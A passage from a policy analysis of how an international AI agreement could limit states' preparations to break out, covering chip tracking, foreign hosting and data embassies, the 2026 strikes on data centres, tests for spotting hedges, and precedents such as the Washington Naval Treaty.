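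The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than a ceiling. It would require monitoring of any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, even if the chips only share a building. To hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in groups small enough to escape the rule, a state would need 6,250 separate sites. But the treaty aims to halt the development of superintelligence, and governments that wanted only to keep their data centres exposed would probably find it too intrusive.

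### Chips made before tracking, and chips made at home

Tracking can't show where existing chips went before it began. Each party would have to declare the chips it already has, and the other would check the declaration against sales records. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report as unaccounted for are a rough upper limit on how many a state could have hidden by the end of 2025, about ten times the 100,000 in the example.

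The problem shrinks once tracking starts, because untracked chips become a smaller share of the world total. A million chips were 5% of that total at the end of 2025 and would be about 0.6% after it doubled three more times. Delaying tracking makes the problem worse, because most of the chips that will exist a year from now haven't been made yet, and they will be just as hard to find if they aren't tracked. An early agreement to record serial numbers would therefore be worth having, even if it didn't limit stocks.

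Domestically made chips are harder to track. A chip that crosses a border leaves records with a foreign seller, a shipping company and two customs services, but a Huawei chip made in China for a Chinese customer may leave none outside the country. You et al. estimate that Huawei's 2025 output was worth 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range is 170,000 wide, which is more than the whole stockpile of 100,000. If China under-reported this output by a tenth, it could set aside 53,000 H100-equivalents in one year without contradicting any outside estimate.

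The only good remedy is to put inspectors in the factories, where they could count wafers, processors and memory as well as finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. China would give up the secrecy of an industry it built to escape American controls, and would want something comparable in return. But most American AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it admits nuclear inspectors even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

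## Foreign hosting arranged in advance

A state can make its chips hard to attack without putting them underground, by running them in an ordinary building in another country. In the worked example, preparation cuts the time this takes from 38 months to 2, a larger reduction than for hardening at home. Most of that preparation consists of routine commercial contracts.

### When a border protects a data centre

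A missile strike on an American data centre in Britain would also be an attack on Britain, which has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO. The attacker would make an enemy of Britain and possibly of its allies. Hosting a data centre abroad does not make the building stronger, so its protection depends on how much the attacker fears or needs the host country.

Hosting chips abroad protects them less against covert or indirect methods than against open attack. A rival can hack a cooling system abroad and deny it, which is much harder to do with a missile. It can also use sanctions or a better offer to get the host to switch the chips off. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns American policymakers of a similar danger, that host states could use their hold over American computing in a diplomatic dispute.

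Being located in other countries did not protect Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Iran struck them in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and its Revolutionary Guard said it did so because Amazon supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) blames Washington for giving the region's data centres a military use. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it probably had little more to lose by offending two American partners. In October, Iran's security chief said that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*).

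The same site might still be safe from a different rival. China buys a lot of Gulf oil, so it would have more to lose than Iran did by bombing Abu Dhabi. An estimate of breakout time therefore has to specify the rival as well as the host.

Hosts can also change their minds. A government that willingly rented space to another country's compute in peacetime may not want to protect that country's attempt to build superintelligence. The best hosts for a breakout are strong states that have already tied their security to that of the country whose compute they host. The United States has many such allies, whereas China's only formal defence ally is North Korea.

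### How much time each arrangement saves

The table uses the earlier figures of 12 months to negotiate, 24 to build and 2 to move in. It also assumes that a treaty settles most legal questions but leaves 4 months of commercial negotiation, and that a host can clear out other customers in a month.

| Arranged before the decision | Still to do | Breakout time (months) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
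| Nothing | Negotiate, build, move in | 38 | 0 |
| Framework treaty | Agree a contract, build, move in | 30 | 8 |
| Option on capacity not yet built | Build, move in | 26 | 12 |
| Option on running capacity that others use | Clear out customers, move in | 3 | 35 |
| Reserved running capacity | Move in | 2 | 36 |
| Legally immune site already running the state's AI | Almost nothing | Under 1 | More than 37 |

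The rival's available time drops from at least 26 months to less than the 9 months it needs once the building exists and its chips are running. Having a treaty matters much less. Even if a willing host could settle everything in one month, an unprepared state would still need 1 + 24 + 2 = 27 months.

An option to take over chips that ordinary customers use in the meantime may be the most attractive arrangement for a state that wants to hedge. Leaving the chips idle would give up a great deal of rent, as with a stockpile, and might make a rival suspicious. The option avoids most of the lost rent and leaves no idle capacity for a rival to notice. Cloud companies already sell cheap computing that they can take back at short notice, so a contract with such a clause wouldn't look strange.

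Legal immunity saves time only by letting a state install its own machines in advance without the host inspecting them or a court seizing them. It also makes the site harder for a rival to understand.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A *data embassy* is a data centre, or part of one, that a state controls on another state's territory under protections modelled on an embassy's. Estonia set up the first. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, governments began to ask how a state would keep its records in a war, and Estonia looked for a site abroad for a server room (Euronews 2019). Ten datasets would be stored there, according to e-Estonia (2020), the government's showcase for its digital services. The servers can also run the most critical public services, according to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*.

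The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's government then sent it to parliament, and the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) contains the full text with explanatory notes. Its main terms are:

- No Luxembourg official, including the police and the army, may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and its data has the status of state archives, which nobody may search or seize.
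- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own. The notes promise physical security to NATO standards.
- Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.
- Estonia may not use the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law.
- Either side can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice.

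According to the notes, the site is not legally an embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, and the people who work there get no immunity.

This room is irrelevant to protecting AI compute, because a store of government records needs very little power. But the same terms would be worrying at a 100-megawatt site. Luxembourg could object if Estonia misused the premises, but it has no right to go in and check. If the two disagreed, each would have up to two months to name an arbitrator, and only after three months could either ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments. In the worked example, a state with reserved capacity has finished moving in by then. A host that gave in to a rival's pressure would have to wait two years to end the arrangement lawfully.

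The agreement has no expiry date, and e-Estonia presents the site as the first of its kind. Monaco signed its own agreement in July 2021 because its territory, about two square kilometres, is too small for a distant backup, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The United Arab Emirates discussed a possible arrangement with India in January 2026, EnterpriseAM reported.

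Estonia signed its deal two years after its project began, and Monaco's took about two and a half years from its first partnership with Luxembourg. The 12 months assumed for negotiation may therefore be too short for a state that starts from nothing in peacetime, though governments can go much faster in an emergency.

### The Saudi proposal

Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar on a commercial scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. The draft provides for three types of hub and for data embassies, which would host a foreign entity's data and systems under a foreign country's law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The foreign state would be the only operator of a "Private Hub", according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*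 (2025).

The public consultation closed in May 2025. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), so nobody can yet rely on its protections.

If the law passes, it could cover most of what a framework treaty would for any state that signs up, a saving of 8 months in the table. The chips would save more time. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to supply 18,000 chips to a Saudi state fund, the first part of a plan for several hundred thousand chips, drawing 500 megawatts, within five years. Saudi Arabia would own those chips, but if they were running next to a zone under foreign control, a foreign tenant might need only a contract to use them.

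### Commercial hosting that also creates an option

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a much bigger project in May 2025. It includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and Washington would allow the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). The first 100 megawatts, which might matter in a breakout, would be 2% of the campus's capacity. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026) reported in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that the Emirates are now revising the plan because of the war.

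There are good commercial reasons for such a campus. American companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad, and the two Gulf states are competing for it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Brookings notes that some American counties have stopped approving data centres, while other countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. The option can exist without anyone planning a breakout. If an American company ran part of the campus, Washington could ask it to give government work priority, and the host would only have to allow it.

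The same is true of the foreign data centres that American cloud companies already own. Washington may therefore get something close to the 3-month row of the table without arranging anything in advance. Published ownership figures don't show how much compute this involves.

Chinese technology companies have rented computing in Southeast Asia, notably in Malaysia, to use Nvidia chips that American export rules keep out of China. This gives Beijing an option too, but a weaker one, because its rival, the United States, controls the supply of the chips and can press the host country and the data centre's owner to end the contract. Chinese-made chips in a Chinese-owned building abroad would be a more dependable backup.

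### Which workloads belong abroad

Brookings published its analysis in August 2026 as the first of a series planned over nine months. It argues that the useful question is which computing can go to which country and on what conditions, but leaves the answer to later papers. According to the analysis, the type of work matters because inference (running a finished model to answer queries) works better close to its users. Training a model can happen almost anywhere, so there is less need to do it abroad.

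The risks are also highest for the work that develops new models, in which Brookings includes the inference that researchers use in their experiments. Such a site holds valuable chips, software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in one place, where a foreign intelligence service could steal or sabotage them. The host may also be able to demand data under its own laws. Brookings adds that moving out would be expensive, and that no deal with a host can guarantee a building's physical safety.

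Egan goes further and would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, with less powerful computing for other partners. Egan names Australia and Britain as possible frontier partners that could relieve American bottlenecks. This is a sensible guard against theft, but it would also put some of the most important American compute in the countries a rival would be most reluctant to attack. Beijing could reasonably see that as a latent preparation, whatever the motive.

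If both governments followed this advice, large foreign sites would normally be used for inference, and one used for training would need an explanation. But a site's current use is weak evidence of what it could do in a breakout, because the chips can often do either job. A state might also want inference in a breakout, for example to run thousands of AI systems as researchers.

### What happened when Amazon's customers had to move

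The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites show how fast ordinary computing can move. According to Haranas, Amazon said in September 2026 that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions since March, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

The ride-hailing company Careem switched to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reported that within days the food-delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were running again, but the app and contact centre of the bank ADCB were still down. EnterpriseAM moved its own website and had to restore missing data by hand.

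Legal permission also came quickly. Emirati banks normally have to keep customer data in the country, but by 10 March the central bank had issued temporary certificates that let them move some of it abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). A willing government can evidently waive a rule in less than 12 months during a crisis.

Customers who had not already copied their data to another country lost the most. Amazon cannot restore data that existed only in one of its three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon's backup across neighbouring zones was designed to survive.

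Amazon has an interest in making the recovery sound smooth, and "most customers" over six months could include many slow moves. The named cases are still good evidence that a company can move an app in days, though they are poor evidence of how quickly it could move AI training.

### Why a training run is harder to move than a bank

A bank's services need modest numbers of common servers, which can be in several places, and any large cloud region is likely to have enough. A large training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips, usually at one site, that constantly exchange results over very fast links. Epoch AI describes near-instant rentals only up to the low thousands of chips, and there is no sign that anyone can rent 100,000 that way. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

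The data would be fairly easy to move. If a training run's data and saved state came to one petabyte (a million gigabytes), a line carrying 100 gigabits per second would move them in about 22 hours. Copying the finished model's weights would take far less time. Unlike a bank, which might not survive a month's shutdown, a training run can stop for a month and then continue from its last saved state.

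Engineers may have to adapt the software to different chips or a different network, which could take days or many weeks. The 2 months in the worked example seem reasonable for a large training run if the chips are already free. Inference would take less time to move. A state that wanted only to run a finished model could spread it over many sites, much as Careem's engineers could use whichever region had room. A limit that applied only to single, very large foreign clusters would not cover this.

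### Four possible limits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred its parties from deploying their missile defences abroad, and a vulnerability agreement could try to ban foreign hosting in the same way. Such a ban would break up a large international business, so milder limits are more realistic.

The parties could publish every hosting contract above a certain size, say 5,000 H100-equivalents. This would expose a formal reservation but not a private letter that promises priority in a crisis. Estonia's agreement is public, but it leaves the choice of equipment and the cost of the lease to later arrangements between officials, so it doesn't reveal the number of servers. The United Nations Charter requires states to register their treaties, and a state can't rely on an unregistered one before a UN body. That rule helps little if the tenant and host both intend to keep their promise. Ordinary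 cloud contracts are numerous and confidential, and a state could split one large reservation among twenty companies. Publication would work only if the parties added up all the contracts held by companies from the same country.

A ceiling on reserved capacity would limit that total. If each party could reserve at most 25,000 H100-equivalents across all foreign hosts, it could not reach 100,000 by making ten small deals. Inspectors could find a hall of idle chips, which would be hard to explain at current rents, but they probably couldn't detect a secret right to push out other customers, because the chips would be in normal use. The parties would also have to decide whether the ceiling covers cloud companies' own foreign sites. Counting them would almost certainly put the United States over the limit on the first day, while excluding them would make the limit bind China much more tightly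 and give Beijing no reason to accept it. A compromise might count only sites with enough AI chips to matter and set each country's ceiling a little above what it has now, which would limit further growth but leave existing foreign capacity available.

A rule against immunity from inspection would work better. The parties would agree not to seek or accept protections like Estonia's for any site that draws more than, say, one megawatt. A small data embassy could stay closed to inspectors, because they could check that it was under the limit by reading a power meter outside the room. A secret promise of immunity would be of little use, because the host would have to turn inspectors away to keep it, and the refusal would alert the other parties. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power without reading any data, which would address cloud companies' objection that customers' data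 might be seen. They would learn how much compute was there, but not who had the first right to use it.

The fourth limit is to make host states parties to the agreement. A host would report large AI sites on its territory, admit inspectors and promise to cut the power to a tenant that broke the rules. A rival could then ask the host to shut a site down before it considered an attack, and a willing host could act within days. The host would also be safer, because a rival has less reason to attack a state that has agreed to switch a site off. The Gulf states might find that attractive after the past year. The host would also need a domestic law that let it override an ordinary cloud contract, and cloud companies would have to know which customers were really working for a foreign government.

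States that refused to join the agreement would be the obvious places to host compute abroad. The parties could limit exports of AI chips to those states, which is practical while so few companies make the most advanced chips. A host state's secret promise to its tenant is harder to deal with. For example, Britain could sign the agreement and privately assure the United States that it would never cut off American compute, and China might not find out until it asked Britain to do so. China would do better to assume such a promise exists and count American compute in Britain as protected from the start.

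## Telling a hedge from ordinary protection

Before 2026, few companies had a pressing reason to put a data centre under rock. Then two wars spread to commercial data centres within eight months, and now almost any owner can give a good reason for thick concrete, spare generators or a backup site abroad. That makes it much harder to identify an owner who is also keeping the option to break out of an agreement.

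### The strikes of 2026

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon's first statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), listed structural damage, loss of power and water damage from putting out fires. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* calls the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, from banking to consumer services. Haranas reports that Amazon was still replacing equipment in September.

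On 11 March a strike hit a Tehran data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard, and interrupted their pay. The same day, a news outlet tied to the Guard listed 29 technology sites in four countries that Iran considered legitimate targets. The sites belonged to seven American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. CSIS points out that these companies have security staff but no air defences.

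A second set of attacks took place in October, during the war in Ukraine. Russian forces had been striking data centres in Kyiv, and Ukraine responded by sending drones against Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. According to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026), drones hit the company's sites at Sasovo on the night of 7 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir that weekend. Yandex has six data centres, and two of the three that Ukraine struck shut down completely.

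The effects spread well beyond Yandex. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes people who could not access their money, an airport with website problems, and diabetics who lost their glucose-monitoring service. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Yandex eventually restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and said the rest was gone, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported that the company also withdrew its financial forecast for the year.

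The fate of Yandex's three supercomputers matters more for breakout. They train the company's AI models on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, and on 16 October the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI. Ten days later Yandex said all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). It told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, that it was installing them at new sites and would keep them apart.

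A company under attack moved its AI hardware out of known buildings within 18 days of the first strike. The machines were small, with fewer than 4,000 chips in total when Yandex launched them in 2021, and they were not yet running again. Even so, the move was dispersal, and its obvious motive was to save the computers.

The Russian government then began to encourage much the same approach nationally. Its digital ministry approved recommendations that sort critical data centres into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The top category covers any site whose loss would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and under the recommendations new sites in that category should be underground or in bunkers. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground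 Data Centers* (2026), reports that the state telecoms company Rostelecom has discussed underground sites with a nickel-mining company. It also reports that a regional governor has proposed building data centres in open-pit coal mines, with parks on top as camouflage.

### Two readings of the Emirati plan

The 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi was originally going to occupy a single site of 26 square kilometres. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Emirates will now probably spread it over sites across the country, according to four of the six people who spoke to Reuters. Officials are considering putting some of it underground, and the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely changes are blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, electronic jammers, and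 interceptors against drones and missiles. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project, should go ahead much as planned with some added protection. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to final.

This can easily be read as prudence. Officials began the review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the campus in a video that showed its location on a map. The location had not been public, and two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) adds that Dubai's new main airport may also get underground parts, which would not be a bid for dominance through AI.

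An analyst in Beijing could read the same plan differently. The Emirati national security adviser, who is the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project. The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips. The plan could put those chips under rock, in a third country, with their own backup power, which would combine three of the four main preparations. If only a tenth of the campus went underground, that would be 500 megawatts, five times the first 100 megawatts that might matter in a breakout. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and did not describe any changes.

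Both readings could be right at different times. A shelter that the Emirates build out of fear of Iran would protect American compute from China just as well, and breakout time depends on what has been built, not why. Motive still matters to a rival, because it cannot inspect or protest about every protected building and needs some way of choosing among them.

### Tests an analyst could apply

**Proportion.** Protection may be a hedge if it goes far beyond the threat its owner claims to face. An owner who fears drones needs nets, jammers, a strong roof and somewhere else to run its services. Eighty metres of rock suggests a fear of much heavier weapons. Price is a rough check. The Insider reports that Russia's recommended measures could raise providers' prices by as much as 10%, which customers might well accept. If protection doubled the price and the owner built it anyway, someone other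 than the customers would probably be paying. Agreeing on the threat is difficult, though, because Iran fired missiles as well as drones at the Gulf.

Empty halls with power and cooling used to be hard to explain, but a state reserve can now account for them. On 2 November President Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their available space and capacity for the state and gave them ten days to comply, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). An analyst who saw only the empty racks might mistake the reserve for a hedge. Full racks are not very reassuring either, because a state that can disconnect customers can free capacity even when every machine is busy. Russia's digital ministry has proposed that operators meet the requirement by disconnecting "non-priority clients", according to Meduza's *Russian data center operators to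 be required to disconnect ‘non-priority clients’* (2026).

**Secrecy.** Hiding a site from the public is weak evidence of a hedge. The Emirates, for example, had a good reason not to publish the location of a site that Iran might bomb. Under an agreement, it would be more telling if the owner hid details from inspectors that it could show them in confidence, such as the size of a hall or the rating of a transformer.

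**Military ownership** is probably the weakest test. Armies have payrolls and records to protect, as the strike on Bank Sepah's data centre showed, and a government that wanted to disguise a hedge would give the project to a commercial company. Ownership by a security official is also less unusual in the Gulf, where ruling families control large businesses, than in Germany.

**Several preparations at one site** are the best of the five signs of a hedge, because of how the critical path works. Tunnels and power save far more time together than separately, so a state that wants a quick breakout needs them in the same place. A state that only fears attack can also combine them, since any underground site needs backup power, so the amounts matter. Floor space, power and cooling far beyond what the installed equipment uses are hard to explain as protection, because the spare capacity holds no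 equipment to protect.

| Test | Emirati campus | Russia since October |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Mostly fits the threat, except perhaps the mountain sites | Bunkers are a strong response to drones |
| Capacity without customers | Large American partners, but no public list of tenants | A 10% reserve by decree |
| Secrecy | Location hidden until Iran published a map | Decree public, new supercomputer sites not |
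| Military ownership | National security adviser controls the lead company | Measures apply to private owners too |
| Several preparations at one site | Possible under the new plan | None reported so far |

The last test would have produced a false alarm in Russia if preparations had been counted across the whole country. Within a month of the first Yandex strike, Russia had recommended bunkers, reserved capacity, and moved towards hosting abroad, which Putin's decree allows if a government commission and the security service agree. Together these steps look like a coordinated hedge, but Russia is years behind in AI, the measures followed real attacks, and they apply to different sites.

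Timing could be a sixth test. If a state started digging a cavern years before anyone bombed a data centre, the project needs some explanation other than such bombings. The test won't help with projects that start now, because they can all be explained as a response to those bombings.

A rival can also learn something about an owner's motive by proposing a limit, such as capping a protected site's power connection at the present load, with room for modest growth. An owner who only wants to survive an air raid would lose fairly little by accepting. Some honest owners would still refuse, because they expect to expand or dislike inspectors. But an owner who accepts gives up most of the hedge, so the offer is worth making even if the rival has misjudged the motive.

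### Most alarms would be false

Hedges are probably rare compared with honest projects, and this makes even a good test unreliable. Suppose analysts watch 200 projects, of which 4 are hedges. Their test catches 80% of the hedges and also raises a false alarm for 10% of the honest projects. On average, they get

- 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 real alarms
- 196 × 0.1 = 19.6 false alarms.

About 14% of alarms (3.2 ÷ 22.8) are therefore real. The test is much better at ruling out hedges than at identifying them. Of the roughly 177 projects that raise no alarm, probably fewer than one is a hedge.

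The figure of 4 hedges is made up, and nobody knows the real number. If 20 of the 200 projects were hedges, 47% of the alarms would be real. The strikes of 2026 probably lowered the share of real alarms by giving honest owners a reason to dig. With 4 hedges and five times as many honest projects, only about 3% of alarms would be real.

Analysts could raise an alarm only when a project fails two tests. If the second test were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 57% of alarms would be real, but the analysts would miss 36% of the hedges instead of 20%. The gain would be smaller in practice because the tests are not independent. For example, an owner who fears being bombed is likely to build thick walls and also keep quiet about them.

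Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the rival responds to an alarm. Acting on every alarm means acting against about six honest owners for each hedge, so it makes sense only if missing one hedge is more than about six times as bad as wrongly acting against one honest owner. Inspection easily meets that standard, since 23 visits to find 3 hedges would be a small burden. Bombing falls far short of it, and even a public accusation might do more harm than good if it persuaded honest owners that they needed deeper bunkers.

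False alarms also reduce warning time, because analysts who have been wrong twenty times will want more evidence the next time, and so will the politicians they report to. In the worked example, a rival facing a fully prepared state has one month to spare, so two more months of doubt would make its response too late.

### Would it be safer if everyone could hedge?

If hedges are this hard to identify, the parties might consider allowing them. Supporters of nuclear disarmament have argued about a similar idea since the 1980s.

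Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that the nuclear powers scrap their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. The usual objection to abolition is that a cheat with a few hidden bombs could dictate to everyone else. Schell answered that the victims would rebuild too, so the cheat's advantage would not last long enough to be worth having. Michael Mazarr developed a related scheme in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995), in which states would keep no assembled, usable nuclear weapons but could reassemble them if another state cheated. In both schemes, the shared ability to rebuild deters cheating.

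Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to create deterrence theory, rejected this in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding nuclear weapons at short notice, along with lists of each other's facilities to destroy. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", in which whoever got the first few weapons could coerce the other countries or attack them before they finished rebuilding.

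To apply this to AI sites, suppose that the rival spends 7 of its 9 months of warning time noticing a breakout and deciding what to do. Instead of attacking, it then breaks out too. The first mover's head start is

head start = time to notice and decide + rival's breakout time − first mover's breakout time.

The table uses 40 months for an unprepared state and 10 for a prepared one, both by the home route.

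| | Rival unprepared | Rival prepared |
|---|---|---|
| First mover unprepared | 7 months ahead | 23 months behind |
| First mover prepared | 37 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

Schell and Mazarr's argument corresponds to the top right cell. An unprepared state that breaks the agreement against a prepared rival finishes 23 months after that rival, so cheating would be pointless. But preparation improves a state's position by 30 months whatever the other side does, so both have a reason to prepare, and Schelling's race happens before either has broken out.

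The first mover's head start is 7 months whether both sides have prepared or neither has, but when both have prepared there is less time to stop the first mover. The rival has 33 months between its decision and the end of the first mover's project if neither side is prepared, but only 3 if both are, and acting takes 2 of those. That would leave little time for diplomacy or for finding out that the whole thing was a mistake.

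Preparation also creates a reason to strike first. Suppose two rivals are each 10 months from breaking out, and one destroys the exposed power line and substation of the other's prepared cavern. If replacing them took the full 30 months, the cavern's owner would be 40 months from breaking out, while the attacker would still be 10 months away. Repairs would probably be quicker, but even a year's advantage might tempt a government that expected war.

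Which side is right depends partly on how much a head start is worth. During those 7 months, the rival's data centres are exposed to attack by a state that has less to fear from retaliation, but they keep running, so the exposure alone doesn't put the rival behind in AI. If AI improves steadily, 7 months of one-sided safety may not decide anything, and Schell's argument holds up fairly well. But if 7 months is enough time for AI systems doing AI research to produce something decisive, the second state to finish gets no benefit from having prepared. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that process to take months or years, so either case is possible on their estimate.

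Mutual hedging also works better if the two sides need about the same time to break out and both know it. That seems unlikely for the United States and China, since China can probably bring in power much faster. A third hedging state would make the problem worse, because each state would have to prepare against the fastest of the others. Schelling argued more generally in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that a disarmed world is stable only if its designers make sure that nobody gains much by rearming first.

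Hedges deter only if they can survive an attack, so states would want their prepared sites deep underground or widely scattered. That would remove the temptation to strike first, but only by removing much of the exposure that the agreement was meant to preserve, which is a problem the nuclear version does not have.

For these reasons, Schelling's argument seems stronger when prepared states can break out in 10 months. It is weaker against slower hedges. If both sides could break out in 24 months, the head start would still be 7 months, but the rival would have 17 months to respond after making its decision. Some hedging may therefore be tolerable if breakout time stays much longer than warning time for both sides.

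### Allowing protection against drones only

Another approach is to limit what a building can withstand, regardless of motive. The parties could allow nets, jammers and reinforced roofs up to an agreed thickness, and ban deep rock cover. Such a roof could stop a typical Iranian Shahed drone, which carries roughly 50 kilograms of explosive, but would be almost irrelevant against the largest American bunker-busting bomb, which carries about 2,400 kilograms in a casing heavy enough to drive it deep underground.

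The measures this rule allows would have protected Amazon's and Yandex's buildings reasonably well, and they include most of the Emirati measures. The rule would not allow the underground and mountain sites, or the bunkers that Russia recommends for its most important new sites, although Russia's advice for existing sites is to make them less visible from the air and add layers of defence. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026), replacing the equipment that Yandex lost may take up to six months, and a government facing that kind of loss may not accept that nets are enough.

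Missiles fall between the two threats. A ballistic missile can carry several hundred kilograms of explosive and arrives much faster than a drone. A roof that could stop one would also stop many of the ordinary bombs in the American and Chinese arsenals, so the parties would have to decide how much protection against Iran to allow the Emirates. Interceptors are an alternative to concrete, and a battery that can stop a few Iranian missiles would not stop a large American or Chinese attack. But interceptors are mobile, so a state could bring in more just before breaking out of the agreement.

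Dispersal does not fit the rule. If the Emirates divided 5 gigawatts equally among 20 sites, each would still have 250 megawatts, and a major power could find and hit all 20. Ukraine, with far fewer resources, hit half of Yandex's data centres in a week. Hundreds of sites would be harder to find and hit, as Mazarr argues, so the parties would need a separate limit on the number of sites.

Drone-proof roofs would also interfere with milder forms of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have options short of open missile strikes, and a small, untraceable drone might be one of them. If every data centre could withstand such drones, a rival would have to rely on hacking, insiders, or heavy weapons that carry a much greater risk of war.

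Some owners might need less hardening if someone else deterred attacks. CSIS proposes that the United States treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on itself, but does not specify which companies. Such a policy might have made Iran hesitate to attack Amazon's buildings, without moving any chips underground. It would also give American compute in the Gulf more of the protection that makes Beijing worry about foreign hosting.

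## How three earlier agreements limited preparations

When motives are unclear, negotiators can limit the preparations themselves, as three earlier agreements did. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted work that would help turn liners into warships, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted radars that could later guide a national missile defence. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 went further by aiming for a particular breakout time.

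### Liners and island bases in the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty to stop a race in battleships. It capped the tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. Japan could have 315,000 tons of capital ships and 81,000 tons of carriers, 60% of what the United States and Britain were each allowed.

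A navy could get round such a cap by having civilian ships designed for quick conversion. Article XIV therefore banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons that would turn them into warships, except that owners could stiffen decks for guns of up to 6 inches in calibre (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The exception suited Britain, whose navy had long relied on armed liners. Early in the Second World War, Britain put old 6-inch guns on about fifty liners.

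The treaty had no inspectors. Each party had to tell the others when it began building a replacement capital ship or carrier, and give the ship's main dimensions, but it did not have to tell them anything about merchant ships. A foreign naval attaché could look at a liner in port, but probably could not see the steel under its deck.

In Article XIX, Britain, Japan and the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, and not to enlarge the repair yards and coast defences already there. They could still replace worn-out equipment. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, because the rule covered British possessions only east of longitude 110° east.

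A fleet that crosses an ocean needs somewhere at the far end to refuel and repair, so the freeze made it slower and riskier for the US Navy to fight near Japan. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting at which American officials discussed how the rule had come about. Japan's navy minister had asked for it in 1921 because he needed something to show his public in return for accepting the 60% ratio. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had first suggested a milder rule that let either country fortify its islands if it notified the other, which could then leave the whole naval agreement.

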